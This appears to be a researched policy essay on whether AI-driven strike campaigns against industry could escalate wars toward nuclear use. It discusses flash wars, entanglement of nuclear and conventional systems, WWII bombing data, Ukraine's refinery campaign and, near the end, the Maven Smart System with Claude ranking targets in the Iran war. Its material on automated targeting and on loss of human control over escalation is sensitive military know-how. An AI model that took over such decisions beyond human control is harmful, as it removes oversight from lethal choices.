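A flash war is a conflict that escalates because automated systems react to one another faster than people can intervene. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official now at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, compares it to a stock market crash. On May 6, 2010, US share prices plunged, wiping out almost $1 trillion in value, and recovered in less than half an hour. According to the official investigation, summarised in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), a single large order for futures contracts triggered the fall, and high-frequency trading programs worsened it by selling in response.

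The programs had formed a feedback loop, with each one's output becoming part of the others' input. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) points out that feedback loops can also lead to ordinary wars, but that flash crashes happen faster. Trading firms have to use programs that act much faster than their staff because their competitors do, so the staff struggle to step in when something goes wrong. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez for the 80,000 Hours podcast, Scharre asks whether armed forces could end up in the same position.

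*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a scenario in which governments program red lines into their drones during tense negotiations to look tough. The programmed responses are too aggressive, so when one side crosses a minor line, the automatic counterattack crosses a more serious line on the other side, and so on. In a campaign against industry, one side's software might respond to a strike on a power station by attacking a drone factory, and the other side's software might then attack a command network, without any person deciding to escalate. The paper's scenario ends with almost everyone on Earth dead, but that outcome requires many more assumptions than the first few exchanges.

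Stock market regulators can suspend trading in a share whose price moves too quickly, but battlefields have no such circuit breakers, as Scharre wrote in Foreign Policy (2018). The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law has proposed a military version. An army could program its own systems to pause, but no one can halt two countries at war the way an exchange can halt all its traders at once, and a side that paused alone might lose.

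The other difference is speed, which makes a flash war less likely. A trading program can sell again within milliseconds, but a long-range drone may take hours to reach a refinery, and someone has to prepare the next one. People still fly most of the drones in Ukraine remotely, according to *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), though some drones can pursue a target on their own after locking onto it. A flash war fought entirely with physical weapons therefore seems far-fetched for now.

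Cyberattacks don't have this built-in delay, and Scharre expects them to be the fastest and most dangerous use of AI. The more plausible danger is that automated cyberattacks and responses, exchanged within seconds, end with an order to launch missiles. The missiles would still take time to arrive, but people might not be able to call them back. A burnt-out refinery also wouldn't recover the same afternoon, as share prices did.

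Scharre's *Hyperwar*, an extract from his book *Four Battlegrounds*, describes a more gradual loss of control. Armies hand over one decision after another to AI to keep up, until leaders can still start a war but can no longer control its escalation or end it when they choose. Scharre considered this unlikely in the near or even medium term.

### Targets that also serve nuclear forces

A communications hub may carry orders to both tank brigades and nuclear missile crews. Strategists use the term "entanglement" for this mixing of conventional and nuclear forces or their support systems. In his 1991 book *Inadvertent Escalation*, the political scientist Barry Posen argued that a country whose nuclear forces came under large-scale conventional attack might use nuclear weapons in response, possibly starting with a limited demonstration.

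James Acton, who co-directs the nuclear policy programme at the Carnegie Endowment, extended the argument to communications and warning systems in *For Better or for Worse* (2019). He is concerned about "incidental attacks", in which one side attacks a radar, satellite or communications link purely to weaken the other's conventional forces. The victim also loses part of its ability to detect a nuclear attack or to send orders to its nuclear forces. It can't tell whether the attacker intended this, and it may fear that a nuclear strike is next. In Ploughshares' *Why the Next Shooting War Could Go Nuclear*, Acton gives the example of Russia attacking American early-warning satellites so that its conventional missiles can get past defences in Europe. This would look to Washington like preparation for nuclear war.

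Acton expects the danger to grow. The United States, and probably Russia and China, increasingly use the same equipment for nuclear and conventional operations, and the United States has cut back on spares to save money. All three are developing plans to attack this shared equipment in a conventional war. China also appears to be considering a policy of launching its missiles as soon as it detects an incoming attack. Under such a policy, losing a warning radar would alarm Beijing much more.

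Attacks on tank factories and steelworks carry little risk of this kind. Entanglement becomes a problem when a campaign against industry reaches network hubs and perhaps the power plants that supply them. Software that ranked targets by how many enemy units depended on them would tend to put a shared hub near the top because so many units rely on it, which is also why attacking it is dangerous. Planners could give the software a list of sites to avoid, and it would probably apply the list more reliably than tired officers would. However, they can list only the shared systems they know about, and governments have good reason to keep those secret.

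Kroenig and Massa (2021), in *Are Dual-Capable Weapon Systems Destabilizing?*, reject the entanglement theory. They say it rests on "use it or lose it", the idea that leaders who fear losing their nuclear weapons will fire them first. They call this a false dilemma because leaders almost always have other options, and they say believers in entanglement rarely explain why starting a nuclear war would ever be the least bad choice. They also argue that nuclear-armed states have used dual-purpose systems, and threatened each other's, for decades without nuclear escalation.

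Kroenig and Massa are right that "use it or lose it" can't explain much by itself, since a leader who fires first still has to expect retaliation. Their case gained support in 2025, when a Ukrainian drone raid hit Russian bombers, some reportedly nuclear-capable, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. But Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Moscow had no reason to fear that a nuclear first strike would follow. The 1991 Gulf War, one of Kroenig and Massa's own cases, is similarly weak evidence because Iraq had no nuclear weapons to lose. No nuclear power has yet waged a long campaign against another's networks, so there is little historical evidence of how one would end.

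### Losing too fast

Acton describes another danger in *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, a 2026 Vox article by Joshua Keating. Suppose the United States uses AI so much better than China does that it rapidly wins a war over Taiwan. This, Acton says, "puts pressure on the Chinese to use nuclear weapons right away." In this scenario, China's leaders understand American intentions correctly. They see that they are about to lose something they consider vital and that only nuclear weapons might still prevent that loss.

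Horowitz notes that a government that expects to lose in days might adopt riskier policies in peacetime, such as planning to launch nuclear weapons on a warning alone or authorising field commanders to use them. Time pressure also makes people rely on quick, intuitive judgements. The AI Frontiers essay notes that during the Cuban missile crisis, many of the most dangerous American ideas came up in the first few days, and the president's advisers later dropped them.

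Horowitz replies that nuclear powers have always planned for conventional defeat, usually assuming they would have little time. A rapid defeat would not necessarily weaken their nuclear deterrent, and the winner would still have to avoid anything that might provoke a nuclear response. This is a good answer to the idea that leaders would panic because they had never considered losing. It is less reassuring about countries whose plans for a losing war include nuclear weapons, because their leaders might use them without panicking.

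Attacks on industry fit this theory poorly, because an army can keep fighting from its stockpiles for months. A sudden loss of power and communications across a whole country would be the exception, because it could disable forces in days. If the same systems served the country's nuclear forces, its leaders would face a rapid defeat and a possible nuclear attack at the same time. Horowitz names shared command systems as the main complication for his argument.

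### Skipping the ladder

Kahn's escalation ladder assumes that countries climb more or less one step at a time, so that each has some chance to stop. Rebecca Hersman, a former head of the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, proposes a different picture in *Wormhole Escalation in the New Nuclear Age* (2020). A wormhole is a hypothetical shortcut between distant points in space. In wormhole escalation, a conflict jumps from a level that nobody would call war to a crisis between nuclear powers, skipping the steps in between.

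Such a jump might begin with a cyberattack that blacks out several cities, along with convincing fake videos in which generals announce that the president has fled. The attacker considers this harassment, well below the level of war, but the targeted government thinks someone is trying to overthrow it and can't be sure its orders will reach its forces. It starts considering measures it had reserved for a threat to its survival. In this example, people make all the decisions, and AI only makes the videos and perhaps helps with the hacking.

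During the Cold War, many strategists were reassured by the stability-instability paradox, the idea that if neither side can win a nuclear war, both may feel safe enough to fight small wars, which then stay small. Hersman thinks this worked partly because the superpowers kept nuclear and conventional systems apart and avoided attacking each other's home territory. But online propaganda and cyberattacks now reach deep into a rival's territory every day. She adds that the paradox never applied well to small nuclear powers such as North Korea, which may have too little territory to survive a first strike and still retaliate.

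Hersman's main example is the crisis between India and Pakistan in February 2019. After a bombing in Kashmir, false stories spread through social media on both sides, and the two air forces attacked each other's territory. India said one of its pilots had shot down a Pakistani F-16, but American officials later counted Pakistan's F-16s and found none missing.

The example also supports the opposite conclusion. Each government could tell its public that it had won, which probably made it easier to stop. Hersman recognises the possibility but calls such a victory "borrowed time", because the next crisis would start from a worse position. A more basic weakness of her theory is that it doesn't specify which events open a wormhole. It is useful as a warning against relying on the ladder, but a government can't use it to judge how risky a particular attack on a power grid would be.

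### Lost signals

Governments often use limited attacks to send a message. An attacker might destroy one power station and spare the five around it, to show that it could do worse and would prefer to negotiate. The message works only if the opponent believes that someone chose to spare the other five. If the opponent knows that software draws up the target list, it may conclude that the other five come later on the list.

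A malfunction could be mistaken for a deliberate attack. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake and caused a diplomatic crisis, even though relations between the two countries were fairly good at the time. Software makes such a mistake harder to explain, and a government that bombed the site on purpose could also blame a malfunction. Investigators can examine a wrong map, but Horowitz points out that outsiders can't observe how much autonomy a weapon had, and that it is difficult to convince anyone that a software failure was an accident.

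AI can also remove a signal that people would have left in. Stephen Herzog of the Middlebury Institute, whom Keating interviewed, imagines a failed launch of a conventional long-range missile at a Chinese target, after which an AI system reassigns the target to a submarine just off the coast. The plan makes military sense, but it could leave China seconds rather than minutes to work out whether it is under nuclear attack. A human planner might have made the same choice, as NATO's planners did with their Tomahawks in Bosnia, but would have had a chance to think about how it would look.

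Automation might instead make some signals clearer. In a 2019 paper that Keating discusses, Horowitz imagines President Kennedy enforcing the 1962 blockade of Cuba with machines programmed to fire on any ship that crossed the line. Cold War strategists compared such commitments to throwing the steering wheel out of the window in a game of chicken. The Soviet Union might have believed an automated threat more readily than one that Kennedy would have to decide to carry out. But Kennedy could not have let an ambiguous case pass, and Horowitz argues that few things matter more to armed forces in a crisis than control over decisions.

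Uncertainty about who or what made a decision can also help both sides back down. A government that doesn't want a larger war can choose to treat a strike on the wrong refinery as a malfunction, even if it privately suspects otherwise. That option depends on strikes being rare, because few leaders could keep calling them accidents in a campaign with hundreds a week.

### Reasons a campaign might stay limited

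There are also good reasons to expect less escalation. Attacks on industry usually work slowly, so the two sides have weeks or months to talk, and the victim can judge from its own falling production how long it can hold out. A surprise attack on missile bases would leave no time for either. But a slow decline can also give the victim a deadline for fighting back. In 1941 Japan's leaders, cut off from American oil, decided to go to war while they still had the fuel to fight.

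Losing machines may also provoke less retaliation than losing people. When Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike and said that killing people would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. Losing drones instead of people might therefore keep a conflict from growing, but it might also prolong it. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that "people will have to suffer and die for wars to end." The argument applies only to the attacker's drones, because people work in the factories, refineries and power plants being attacked.

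The most convincing of these arguments is that uncertainty makes governments cautious. Horowitz observes that armed forces test their equipment carefully and dislike giving up control, although many warnings about AI assume they will rush untested systems into the most dangerous jobs. The AI Frontiers essay similarly argues that leaders, especially autocrats, do not want to hand over the decision to launch nuclear weapons, which would be the most important of their lives. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military found none about nuclear decisions.

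This caution probably won't extend to bombing refineries. Governments hold back on nuclear launch because one mistake could destroy the country, but in a conventional campaign each decision looks small and delay has an obvious downside. The same essay reports that US forces struck more than 10,000 targets in the first four weeks of the 2026 war with Iran, and that AI helped sort them.

### Horowitz on confidence and trust

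Horowitz argues that the pessimists and the optimists could each be right at different times and about different countries. Much depends on how sure a nuclear-armed state is of its second-strike capability. A state with submarines that nobody can find gains little from handing early warning or retaliation to AI, so it has no reason to risk a serious error. But a state that fears losing its weapons in the first hour might accept that risk, because an automated system could respond before the attack destroyed them.

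This would explain why American officials have shown little enthusiasm for AI in nuclear command, while Russia has shown interest in uncrewed nuclear-armed vehicles. Horowitz expects North Korea and perhaps Pakistan to be even more tempted. Autocrats have another motive, since they often distrust their own soldiers and might prefer machines that can't refuse an order.

AI could itself undermine a state's confidence by making its missiles easier to find. Horowitz, like Fearon, is sceptical, but for practical reasons. Tracking every mobile launcher in a large country is hard, and the launchers may move before a strike arrives. Finding submarines would take enormous numbers of sensors and much better batteries. He adds that the danger would grow if the technology advanced faster than most experts assumed. It already has in some fields. Researchers in a 2017 survey he cites expected, on average,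 that AI would take about 45 years to do mathematical research, but it took less than ten.

The other half of the theory is about how far people trust a new technology compared with how well it works. Horowitz describes three periods:

| Period | Trust compared with performance | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | People trust the system more than it deserves | They act on its errors |
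| Trust gap | The system has improved, but people trust it less than it deserves | They ignore correct warnings or refuse useful tools |
| Calibration | Trust roughly matches performance | Errors remain, but people know where to expect them |

Horowitz illustrates over-trust with the Patriot air-defence system, which misidentified friendly aircraft as threats in 2003. Its operators trusted it too much, and people died as a result. He illustrates the trust gap with the American Civil War, in which leading Union generals preferred muzzle-loading rifles to better breech-loaders that were already available, which probably made their army less effective. In a nuclear crisis, the equivalent would be officers ignoring an AI system that had correctly identified an alarm as false.

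Horowitz considers the first period the most dangerous for strategic stability. The worst case is a system that excites its buyers before it is reliable enough for the job. Slightly too much distrust might even be useful in early warning, where believing a false alarm could be catastrophic. The periods don't have to follow in order. An accident can set trust back by years, and different armies, or officers in the same army, can be in different periods at once.

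AI adds a further complication because the system people are learning to trust keeps changing. The Union generals had years to get used to the same rifle, but an army that has learned one AI model's weaknesses may have to start again within months, when it receives a replacement with different ones.

Horowitz's theory is mainly about nuclear systems and applies differently to a campaign against industry. An attacker with secure nuclear forces may feel safe letting AI choose which refineries and power plants to strike, because it doubts the victim would dare to retaliate with nuclear weapons. The victim's confidence in its own nuclear forces then matters more than the attacker's. If the strikes damage networks that those forces also use, the victim may doubt its ability to launch a second strike and hastily automate its forces, as Horowitz fears, during a war and with no time for testing.

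## What bombing did to German industry and is doing to Russian refineries

Whether a campaign against industry escalates a war depends partly on how well the campaign works. A country that can repair its plants within weeks has less reason to take drastic action than one that is running out of fuel. The Allied bombing of Germany in the Second World War provides the most detailed record of how production falls and recovers under attack. Ukraine's drone attacks on Russian refineries are the closest modern equivalent and the first sustained campaign against the industry of a nuclear-armed country.

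### Ball bearings and aircraft

In November 1944 the US government set up the Strategic Bombing Survey to find out what the bombing had achieved. Its investigators followed the Allied armies into Germany, questioned nearly all the surviving leaders, and collected records from safe-deposit boxes, barns and a hen house. Air University Press' *The United States Strategic Bombing Surveys* (1987) reprints their summary reports.

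Ball bearings looked like an ideal target because German war production required them and plants around one town, Schweinfurt, made about half the supply. American bombers attacked the town on August 17, 1943, and its September output was 35% of the earlier level. A second raid on October 14 again did severe damage, but the Americans lost 62 of their 228 bombers and did not return for four months.

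During the break in the raids, a German official with first claim on workers and materials dispersed production to other sites, engineers redesigned equipment to use other kinds of bearing, and factories drew on large stocks. The bombs had also damaged the machine tools much less than the buildings around them. Output was back to its old level by the autumn of 1944, and the Survey found no evidence that the raids had measurably affected essential war production.

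Aircraft factories recovered even faster. In late February 1944 and the weeks that followed, the Allies hit every known aircraft plant in Germany, yet the German air force received more planes in March than in January. It received 39,807 in 1944, compared with 15,596 in 1942. German industry had a lot of slack because many factories still ran only one shift a day. The raids helped defeat the German air force mainly because its fighters came up to meet the bombers and American escorts shot them down.

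### Oil and railways

From May 1944 the Allies attacked Germany's synthetic fuel plants, its only source of aviation gasoline. The plants' output fell from an average of 316,000 tons a month before the attacks to 107,000 tons in June and 17,000 in September. Germany assigned as many as 350,000 people to repair, rebuild and disperse the plants. The largest, at Leuna, was partly running again about ten days after the first raid. But the Allies attacked Leuna 22 times in a year, and its output over that year averaged 9% of capacity.

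Germany could not easily break up and move such large, complex plants, and its small fuel reserve was almost gone within six months. Early in 1945 Soviet troops overran 1,200 German tanks that could not move for lack of fuel. The plants also made much of the nitrogen Germany needed for explosives, and munitions factories had to start padding out shells with rock salt.

Attacks on railways and canals had the widest effect, and the Survey called them the decisive blow to the German economy. The number of freight cars loaded each week fell from about 900,000 in August 1944 to 550,000 by late December and 214,000 by early March 1945. Undamaged factories could not get coal or deliver their goods.

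These figures combine the effects of bombing with those of the Allied armies' advance. Soviet troops took Romania's oil fields in August 1944, and lost territory accounts for nearly a third of the fall in German steel production later that year. The Allies also dropped more than three times as many bombs on Germany in the second half of 1944 as in all of 1943. They dropped only about 12,000 tons on the ball-bearing industry, half of one per cent of the total, so it may have been a reasonable target that they attacked too lightly and too seldom.

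Allied planners also misunderstood parts of the German economy. They largely spared its power stations, partly because they thought the grid could make up for local losses by switching power between regions. German records later showed that it could not. AI might help an attacker avoid that kind of mistake, but the Allies knew what they wanted to hit at Leuna and still needed a year.

### Damage against repair

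A simple model shows why repeated attacks matter so much. Suppose attacks shut down a plant λ times per month of running, on average, and each shutdown lasts τ months. The plant runs for 1/λ months between shutdowns, so the share of time it spends offline is

τ / (1/λ + τ) = λτ / (1 + λτ)

Suppose an attacker shuts the plant down once for every two months it runs (λ = 0.5), and each repair takes a month (τ = 1). The plant is then offline 33% of the time. If its engineers halve the repair time, that falls to 20%, and the attacker has to shut the plant down twice as often to get back to 33%. These numbers are illustrative.

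In this model, the share of time a plant is offline depends only on the product λτ, and raising λτ brings diminishing returns. The plant is offline 50% of the time when λτ is 1, 67% when it is 2, and 80% when it is 4. Holding a plant to 9% of its capacity, as at Leuna, would take a λτ of about 10. AI that planned raids faster could raise λ if the attacker had enough drones to carry them out. AI could also help the defender lower τ, for example by finding spare parts and rerouting supplies.

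Real plants often keep running at part capacity, and an attack during repairs can make the repairs take longer. The model also covers only one plant, whereas a country can make up for some of its losses with idle capacity elsewhere, which Russia had plenty of in 2025.

### Ukraine's refinery campaign

Ukraine attacked Russian refineries in 2024, but most of them kept running at least partly and returned to full output within weeks. After a moratorium on such strikes in the middle of 2025, Ukraine began a much heavier campaign that August, with drones that could fly farther, carry more explosive and hit the same plant more often.

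By early October, some news outlets were claiming that Russia had lost 38% of its refining capacity. Vakulenko (2025), in *Have Ukrainian Drones Really Knocked Out 38% of Russia's Oil Refining Capacity?*, explained that this was the combined capacity of the 16 refineries that drones had attacked in August and September. Russia would have lost that much only if all 16 had shut down completely and stayed shut. Industry analysts estimated that Russia was still refining just under 5 million barrels a day, compared with the about 4 million that a 38% loss would have left.

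Russia also had much more refining capacity than it needed. Its refineries could nominally process 327 million tons of oil a year, but they never processed more than about 270 million. Russia used only about 120 million tons of oil products a year at home and exported the rest. Vakulenko compared the industry to a man taking repeated punches, who survives each one but finds it harder each time to recover.

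Russian refineries recovered well at first. According to Meduza's *Ukraine's long-range strikes are reaching twice as deep but not surging* (2026), the capacity offline peaked at 1.6 million barrels a day in mid-September 2025 and was back to normal by late October, although the attacks had eased only slightly. Refineries had learned to make quick repairs or switch to spare equipment. Meduza also counted strikes that independent projects had located from videos, which averaged 35 a month in 2025 and 32 a month in early 2026. Since the pace had not risen, Meduza concluded in May 2026 that refineries were probably doing little worse than the year before.

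They were in fact doing worse. The analytics firm OilX estimated that Russia refined 4.58 million barrels a day that May, the lowest level since 2009. Re:Russia's *The Second Theatre of War* (2026), which relied on Ukrainian news reports, also found no increase in the number of successful strikes. But it argued that each strike now did more damage, because the drones carried heavier warheads and Ukraine hit the same plants repeatedly. In the model's terms, λ had stayed about the same while τ had grown, so counting strikes would not have revealed the change.

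On July 4 the Ukrainian General Staff said Ukraine had idled 42.74% of Russia's refining capacity. Euromaidan Press' *General Staff says Ukraine knocked out 42% of Russia's refining* (2026) also reported other estimates. A Ukrainian energy analyst thought half of the capacity was offline, while the International Energy Agency and industry sources cited by Reuters put it between 33% and 40%. These estimates are too far apart to justify the General Staff's two decimal places. The shortage was real, though, and by mid-June Russia was rationing gasoline in 53 regions. In October Ukraine's defence ministry raised its claim to more than 51% (Stanovych, *Ukraine says its strikes have knocked out more than 51%*, 2026).

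### Capacity hit and output lost

Much of the disagreement comes from confusing the capacity of the refineries that drones have hit with the output Russia has lost. On November 10, 2026, Meduza's *Reuters* (2026) carried a headline that Ukraine had "knocked out" 30% of Russia's refining capacity. According to its text, the refineries Ukraine had hit accounted for about 30% of capacity, and some of them may have been running at reduced output.

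Eight days later Reuters, citing two industry sources, reported that refining had fallen 45% since late October, from over 700,000 tons a day to around 400,000. The sources said the affected plants had 54% of Russia's capacity, but that average refining in November was only 5% to 10% below September and October levels (*Drone attacks nearly halve Russia's November oil refining, sources say*, The Jerusalem Post).

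These figures are compatible. If November's average was a little over 500,000 tons a day, the average for September and October was probably around 550,000. The 700,000 tons at the end of October was therefore an unusually high starting point. Refineries reached it after about two weeks of lighter attacks, which gave them time for repairs. The low point in November was about a quarter below the average for the two previous months.

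Later data support this reading. RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine’s strikes on refineries revert Russian oil refining to past levels* cites estimates from the analytics firm Kpler that Russian refining fell 24% in a month, from 4.2 million barrels a day in October to 3.2 million in November, a level last seen in 1998–1999.

| Source | What the figure measures | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Vakulenko, October 2025 | Capacity of plants hit in August and September 2025 | 38%, as an upper limit |
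| Meduza, May 2026 | Capacity offline at the peak in September 2025 | 1.6 million barrels a day, about 25% |
| Ukrainian General Staff, July 2026 | Refining that Ukraine says it has idled | 42.74% |
| Reuters, November 2026 | Capacity of plants hit since late October 2026 | 54% |
| Reuters, November 2026 | Fall in daily refining since late October 2026 | 45% |
| Kpler, December 2026 | Fall in average refining from October to November 2026 | 24% |

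Ukraine and Russia both have reasons to distort the damage figures. Ukraine wants to show that the campaign is working, and Russia classifies almost all its oil data. A country under attack may even want to exaggerate the damage. According to the Survey, Hitler ordered officials not to contradict a New York Times report that bombing had halved production in the Ruhr, because he wanted to create that impression. The British attack on Ruhr steel in 1943 had cut production by about 10%. Software that decided when to strike again would have to work from the same unreliable information. Satellites can help, but they mostly detect large fires and cannot show how soon a plant will restart.

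Even by cautious estimates, Russia has lost most of the margin between what it refines and what it uses at home. At 400,000 tons a day, it was refining about 146 million tons a year, not far above the 120 million tons of products it normally used domestically. In October and November it imported more diesel than in any similar period since at least 2006. The army may still have enough fuel, since governments usually supply their forces first. German military trains, for example, had priority over all others and kept moving for months while civilian traffic collapsed.

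### How much the drones decide

People still choose the targets in Ukraine's campaign. When Zelensky decided in October 2026 to spare Russia's refineries for a few days, strikes on them apparently stopped while drones kept attacking other places. Ukraine rarely discloses which weapons it has used, so it is harder to tell how much the drones do by themselves in flight.

At the start of 2026, some of Russia's most effective drones depended on human pilots. *Russia’s Quest to Intensify The Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* (2026), a study by the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, describes drone attacks on vehicles and railways up to 100 kilometres behind the front. Pilots steered the drones over Starlink, a commercial satellite network. On February 1 its owner, SpaceX, blocked Russian users in Ukraine, and such long-range attacks became harder.

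Autonomous drones would not need such a link, and Ukrainian investigators believe Russia is testing them. The drone used in the Zaporizhzhia attack on July 6 had a small Nvidia computer where its antenna should have been, according to *‘Attacks will be fully autonomous’* (2026), an Al Jazeera article reprinted by the Dominican Republic Post. NTB's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), a Norwegian summary of the New York Times investigation, reports that the investigators based their conclusion on computers from drones that had failed to explode. The data was not encrypted, and they worked out from the stored images and code what the software was programmed to find.

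Some of this evidence comes from sources other than Ukraine. The New York Times photographed the drone and its computer, and Nvidia confirmed that the chips were its own, though it said they had many uses. The missing antenna suggests that nobody was steering the drone by radio, but a drone without AI can also fly to preset coordinates. The claim that software picked the final target therefore rests mainly on data that Ukrainian investigators analysed.

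Software may have more influence at headquarters. Ukraine's DELTA system and Russia's Svod combine reports from drones and other sensors on a live map, and both armies say a commander then chooses among the options. Marina Miron of King's College London told Al Jazeera that outsiders cannot check this, and that commanders under pressure often do what AI suggests. These systems are most useful at the front, where targets move and minutes matter. An attacker gains much less from finding a refinery quickly, because it stays in the same place for decades.

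Ukraine's campaign is weak evidence about what would happen if AI ran one, because its growth has come more from large numbers of cheap drones than from software that makes decisions. According to Stanovych, Ukraine tripled its production and purchases of long-range strike drones in 2026.

### Russia's attacks on power and railways

Russia has tried throughout the war to deprive Ukrainian civilians of power, heat and running water. It was attacking the grid long before August 2025, so the refinery campaign did not start those attacks, though it may have intensified them. UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s Answer to Trump’s Energy Ceasefire?* reports that Russia struck Ukraine's energy infrastructure 76 times in one week of October 2026. Zelensky said the attacks had left 600,000 people without power, according to The Straits Times' *Ukraine resumes strikes on Russian refineries as Zelensky says ‘we’re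 done’* (2026).

Russia has also attacked the railways, which carry more than 63% of Ukraine's freight. A Ukrainian minister quoted by ISW said in November 2025 that Russia had struck the rail system 800 times since January and had tripled the pace since July. The railway operator suspended some trains to cities near the front. The disruption has been much smaller than in Germany, where weekly freight loadings fell by about three quarters in little more than six months.

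Russia and Ukraine have expanded their campaigns at the same time. In November 2026 Russia's defence ministry reported the largest overnight drone attack on the country since the war began, while Russia was stepping up its own drone and missile strikes. Ukraine has also begun hitting a wider range of targets. In October its drones shut down a data centre run by the Russian technology company Yandex, and people in dozens of cities could no longer order taxis. It was the third strike on the firm's facilities in four days. AsiaOne's *Trump says Russia and Ukraine agree to an 'energy ceasefire'* (2026) reports that the outages reached Kazakhstan, Belarus and Armenia, which are not in the war.

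### The energy ceasefire

On October 11, 2026, President Trump announced on social media that Russia and Ukraine had agreed to an "energy ceasefire" but gave no details. He had made a similar announcement in September, and nothing had come of it. Zelensky said Ukraine was ready to stop if Russia did. Russia attacked a power plant in Kharkiv that evening, after the post.

Zelensky said that Ukraine stopped striking energy facilities for three days. Meduza's *‘We’re done’* (2026) reports that he then told the Financial Times the pause was over, complaining that Russia had continued its attacks and that the United States had not warned Ukraine of incoming ballistic missiles. Ukrainian drones hit a refinery on October 15. DeCamp (2026) reported in *Ukraine Hits Russian Oil Refinery as Zelensky Says He’s ‘Done’* that the Kremlin's spokesman said Russia had not noticed any halt. Reuters found that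 Ukrainian strikes did ease for about two weeks, but from late October they came almost daily.

Moscow had not publicly accepted a truce, so there was no real agreement to break. But the episode shows why a limited truce over industry is difficult even when one side is willing. Ukraine kept launching drones at other targets, so Russia would have had to notice that refineries were no longer among the many sites under attack. The pause also hurt Ukraine by giving Russian refineries time for repairs, as the four-month break after Schweinfurt had helped the German bearing industry, and any side that pauses first in such a campaign gives up some of what its earlier attacks achieved.

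The pressure for a truce came from outside the war. Trump blamed Ukraine for high American diesel prices shortly before congressional elections, and had just agreed to buy diesel from Russia. Re:Russia describes an earlier case, in April 2026, when Ukraine stopped attacking Russia's main oil export ports. The most plausible reason is that the United States and European allies asked it to, because the war with Iran had already disrupted the oil market. Attacks on an industry that sells worldwide soon affect countries that are not fighting. In the First World War, German attacks on shipping helped to bring the United States into the war, but in this case outside pressure restrained the attacker.

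That restraint worked because Ukraine needs American intelligence and satellite communications. An attacker with drones that could navigate on their own and software that could analyze intelligence would have less reason to listen to an ally.

### Nuclear threats and the bomber raid

The most direct attack on Russia's nuclear forces was the drone raid on its bomber bases on June 1, 2025, before the main refinery campaign. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, while American officials put the number at about 20. Russia's nuclear doctrine allows for nuclear use in response to attacks that could disrupt its ability to retaliate, but Russia responded with a series of large conventional attacks on Ukrainian cities. The raid left Russia's ability to retaliate largely intact because submarines and land-based missiles carry most of its warheads.

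Ukraine has since also attacked the industry that produces those missiles. In February 2026, according to Re:Russia, it struck a plant that makes parts for several missile systems, including the Yars, an intercontinental nuclear missile. Damage to such a plant may delay new missiles but doesn't affect those already in service, so it is less alarming than an attack on a missile base.

Russia widened its nuclear doctrine in November 2024 to cover conventional attacks that threaten its territorial integrity and mass missile or drone attacks across its border. Ukraine's attacks have met the second condition many times if it is read literally. The Institute for the Study of War thinks Russian officials make nuclear threats so that Western governments will press Ukraine to stop its strikes (*Кремль використовує ядерну риторику, щоб змусити Захід зупинити українські удари*, 2026).

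Dmitry Medvedev, the deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, made the latest of these threats in November 2026, writing in an article that Ukraine and NATO had already created situations in which Russia could consider a nuclear strike. Medvedev has often made such statements and has little direct power (Sanders, 2026, *Putin ally warns NATO has crossed Russia's nuclear strike red line*). His article was milder than the headlines. According to Савенко (2026), in *Медведев объяснил, почему Россия не применила ядерное оружие*, Medvedev wrote that events had not yet made nuclear use directly necessary, and he discussed a pre-emptive strike in connection with a different case, a Western country giving Ukraine nuclear weapons.

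### What the absence of nuclear use shows

Russia has not used nuclear weapons in sixteen months of heavy attacks on its refineries, which is good evidence that bombing a nuclear power's industry does not quickly lead to nuclear war. It also shows that the conditions a published doctrine gives for using nuclear weapons can be much broader than those under which leaders would really use them. Russia's leaders have evidently not regarded rationed gasoline and lost exports as a threat to the state's survival.

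Several things made restraint easier for Russia. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, and refineries are much less entangled with nuclear forces than communications hubs are. Russia could also retaliate against Ukraine's power grid and railways without using nuclear weapons. A campaign between the United States and China could lack all these advantages, especially if it began with attacks on networks.

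Sixteen months is also a short time in which to observe a rare event. If each month of the campaign had carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, for example, there would still have been a 72% chance of no nuclear use in sixteen months (0.98¹⁶). At 10% a month, that chance would have been only 19%. The record is therefore a good reason to doubt that the risk was as high as 10% a month, but it is only weak evidence against a risk of 2% a month, which would still be enormous.

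Russia also had time to adjust. It could repair the damage from the 2024 raids within weeks, the first wave in 2025 peaked and faded, and the worst losses came only in November 2026. At each stage its leaders could see that they had survived the previous one. If AI let an attacker begin at the intensity Ukraine took more than two years to reach, the victim would have to judge within days whether the attacks threatened its survival, with no earlier stage to compare them to.

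## The AI-assisted air war on Iran's arms industry and Iran's strikes on data centres

In the American and Israeli air war on Iran, which began on February 28, 2026, software helped choose the targets, which included Iran's arms factories. People choose the targets in Ukraine's refinery campaign, so the Iran war is the closest real case to an AI-run campaign against industry. It is only a partial case, because industry was one target among several and people kept the authority to order strikes.

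### What the Maven Smart System did

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to help analysts search drone footage. The project led to the Maven Smart System, built mainly by the software company Palantir. The system puts intelligence from many sources on one map. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, was already using 179 data sources in 2024. Image-recognition models search satellite and drone pictures and draw yellow boxes around possible targets. A user can then select one, compare the forces that could strike it, order the attack and watch the result. Officers used to move this information by hand between eight or nine systems.

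Anthropic's language model Claude became part of the system in late 2024. Officers could question it in ordinary language, and it could look for patterns across thousands of detections. According to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), commanders could use the combined system to list targets by type and rank them by strategic importance. After a strike, the system could review damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* summarises a Washington Post report that the system suggested hundreds of targets, and a Guardian report that it also recommended weapons and evaluated the legal grounds for strikes.

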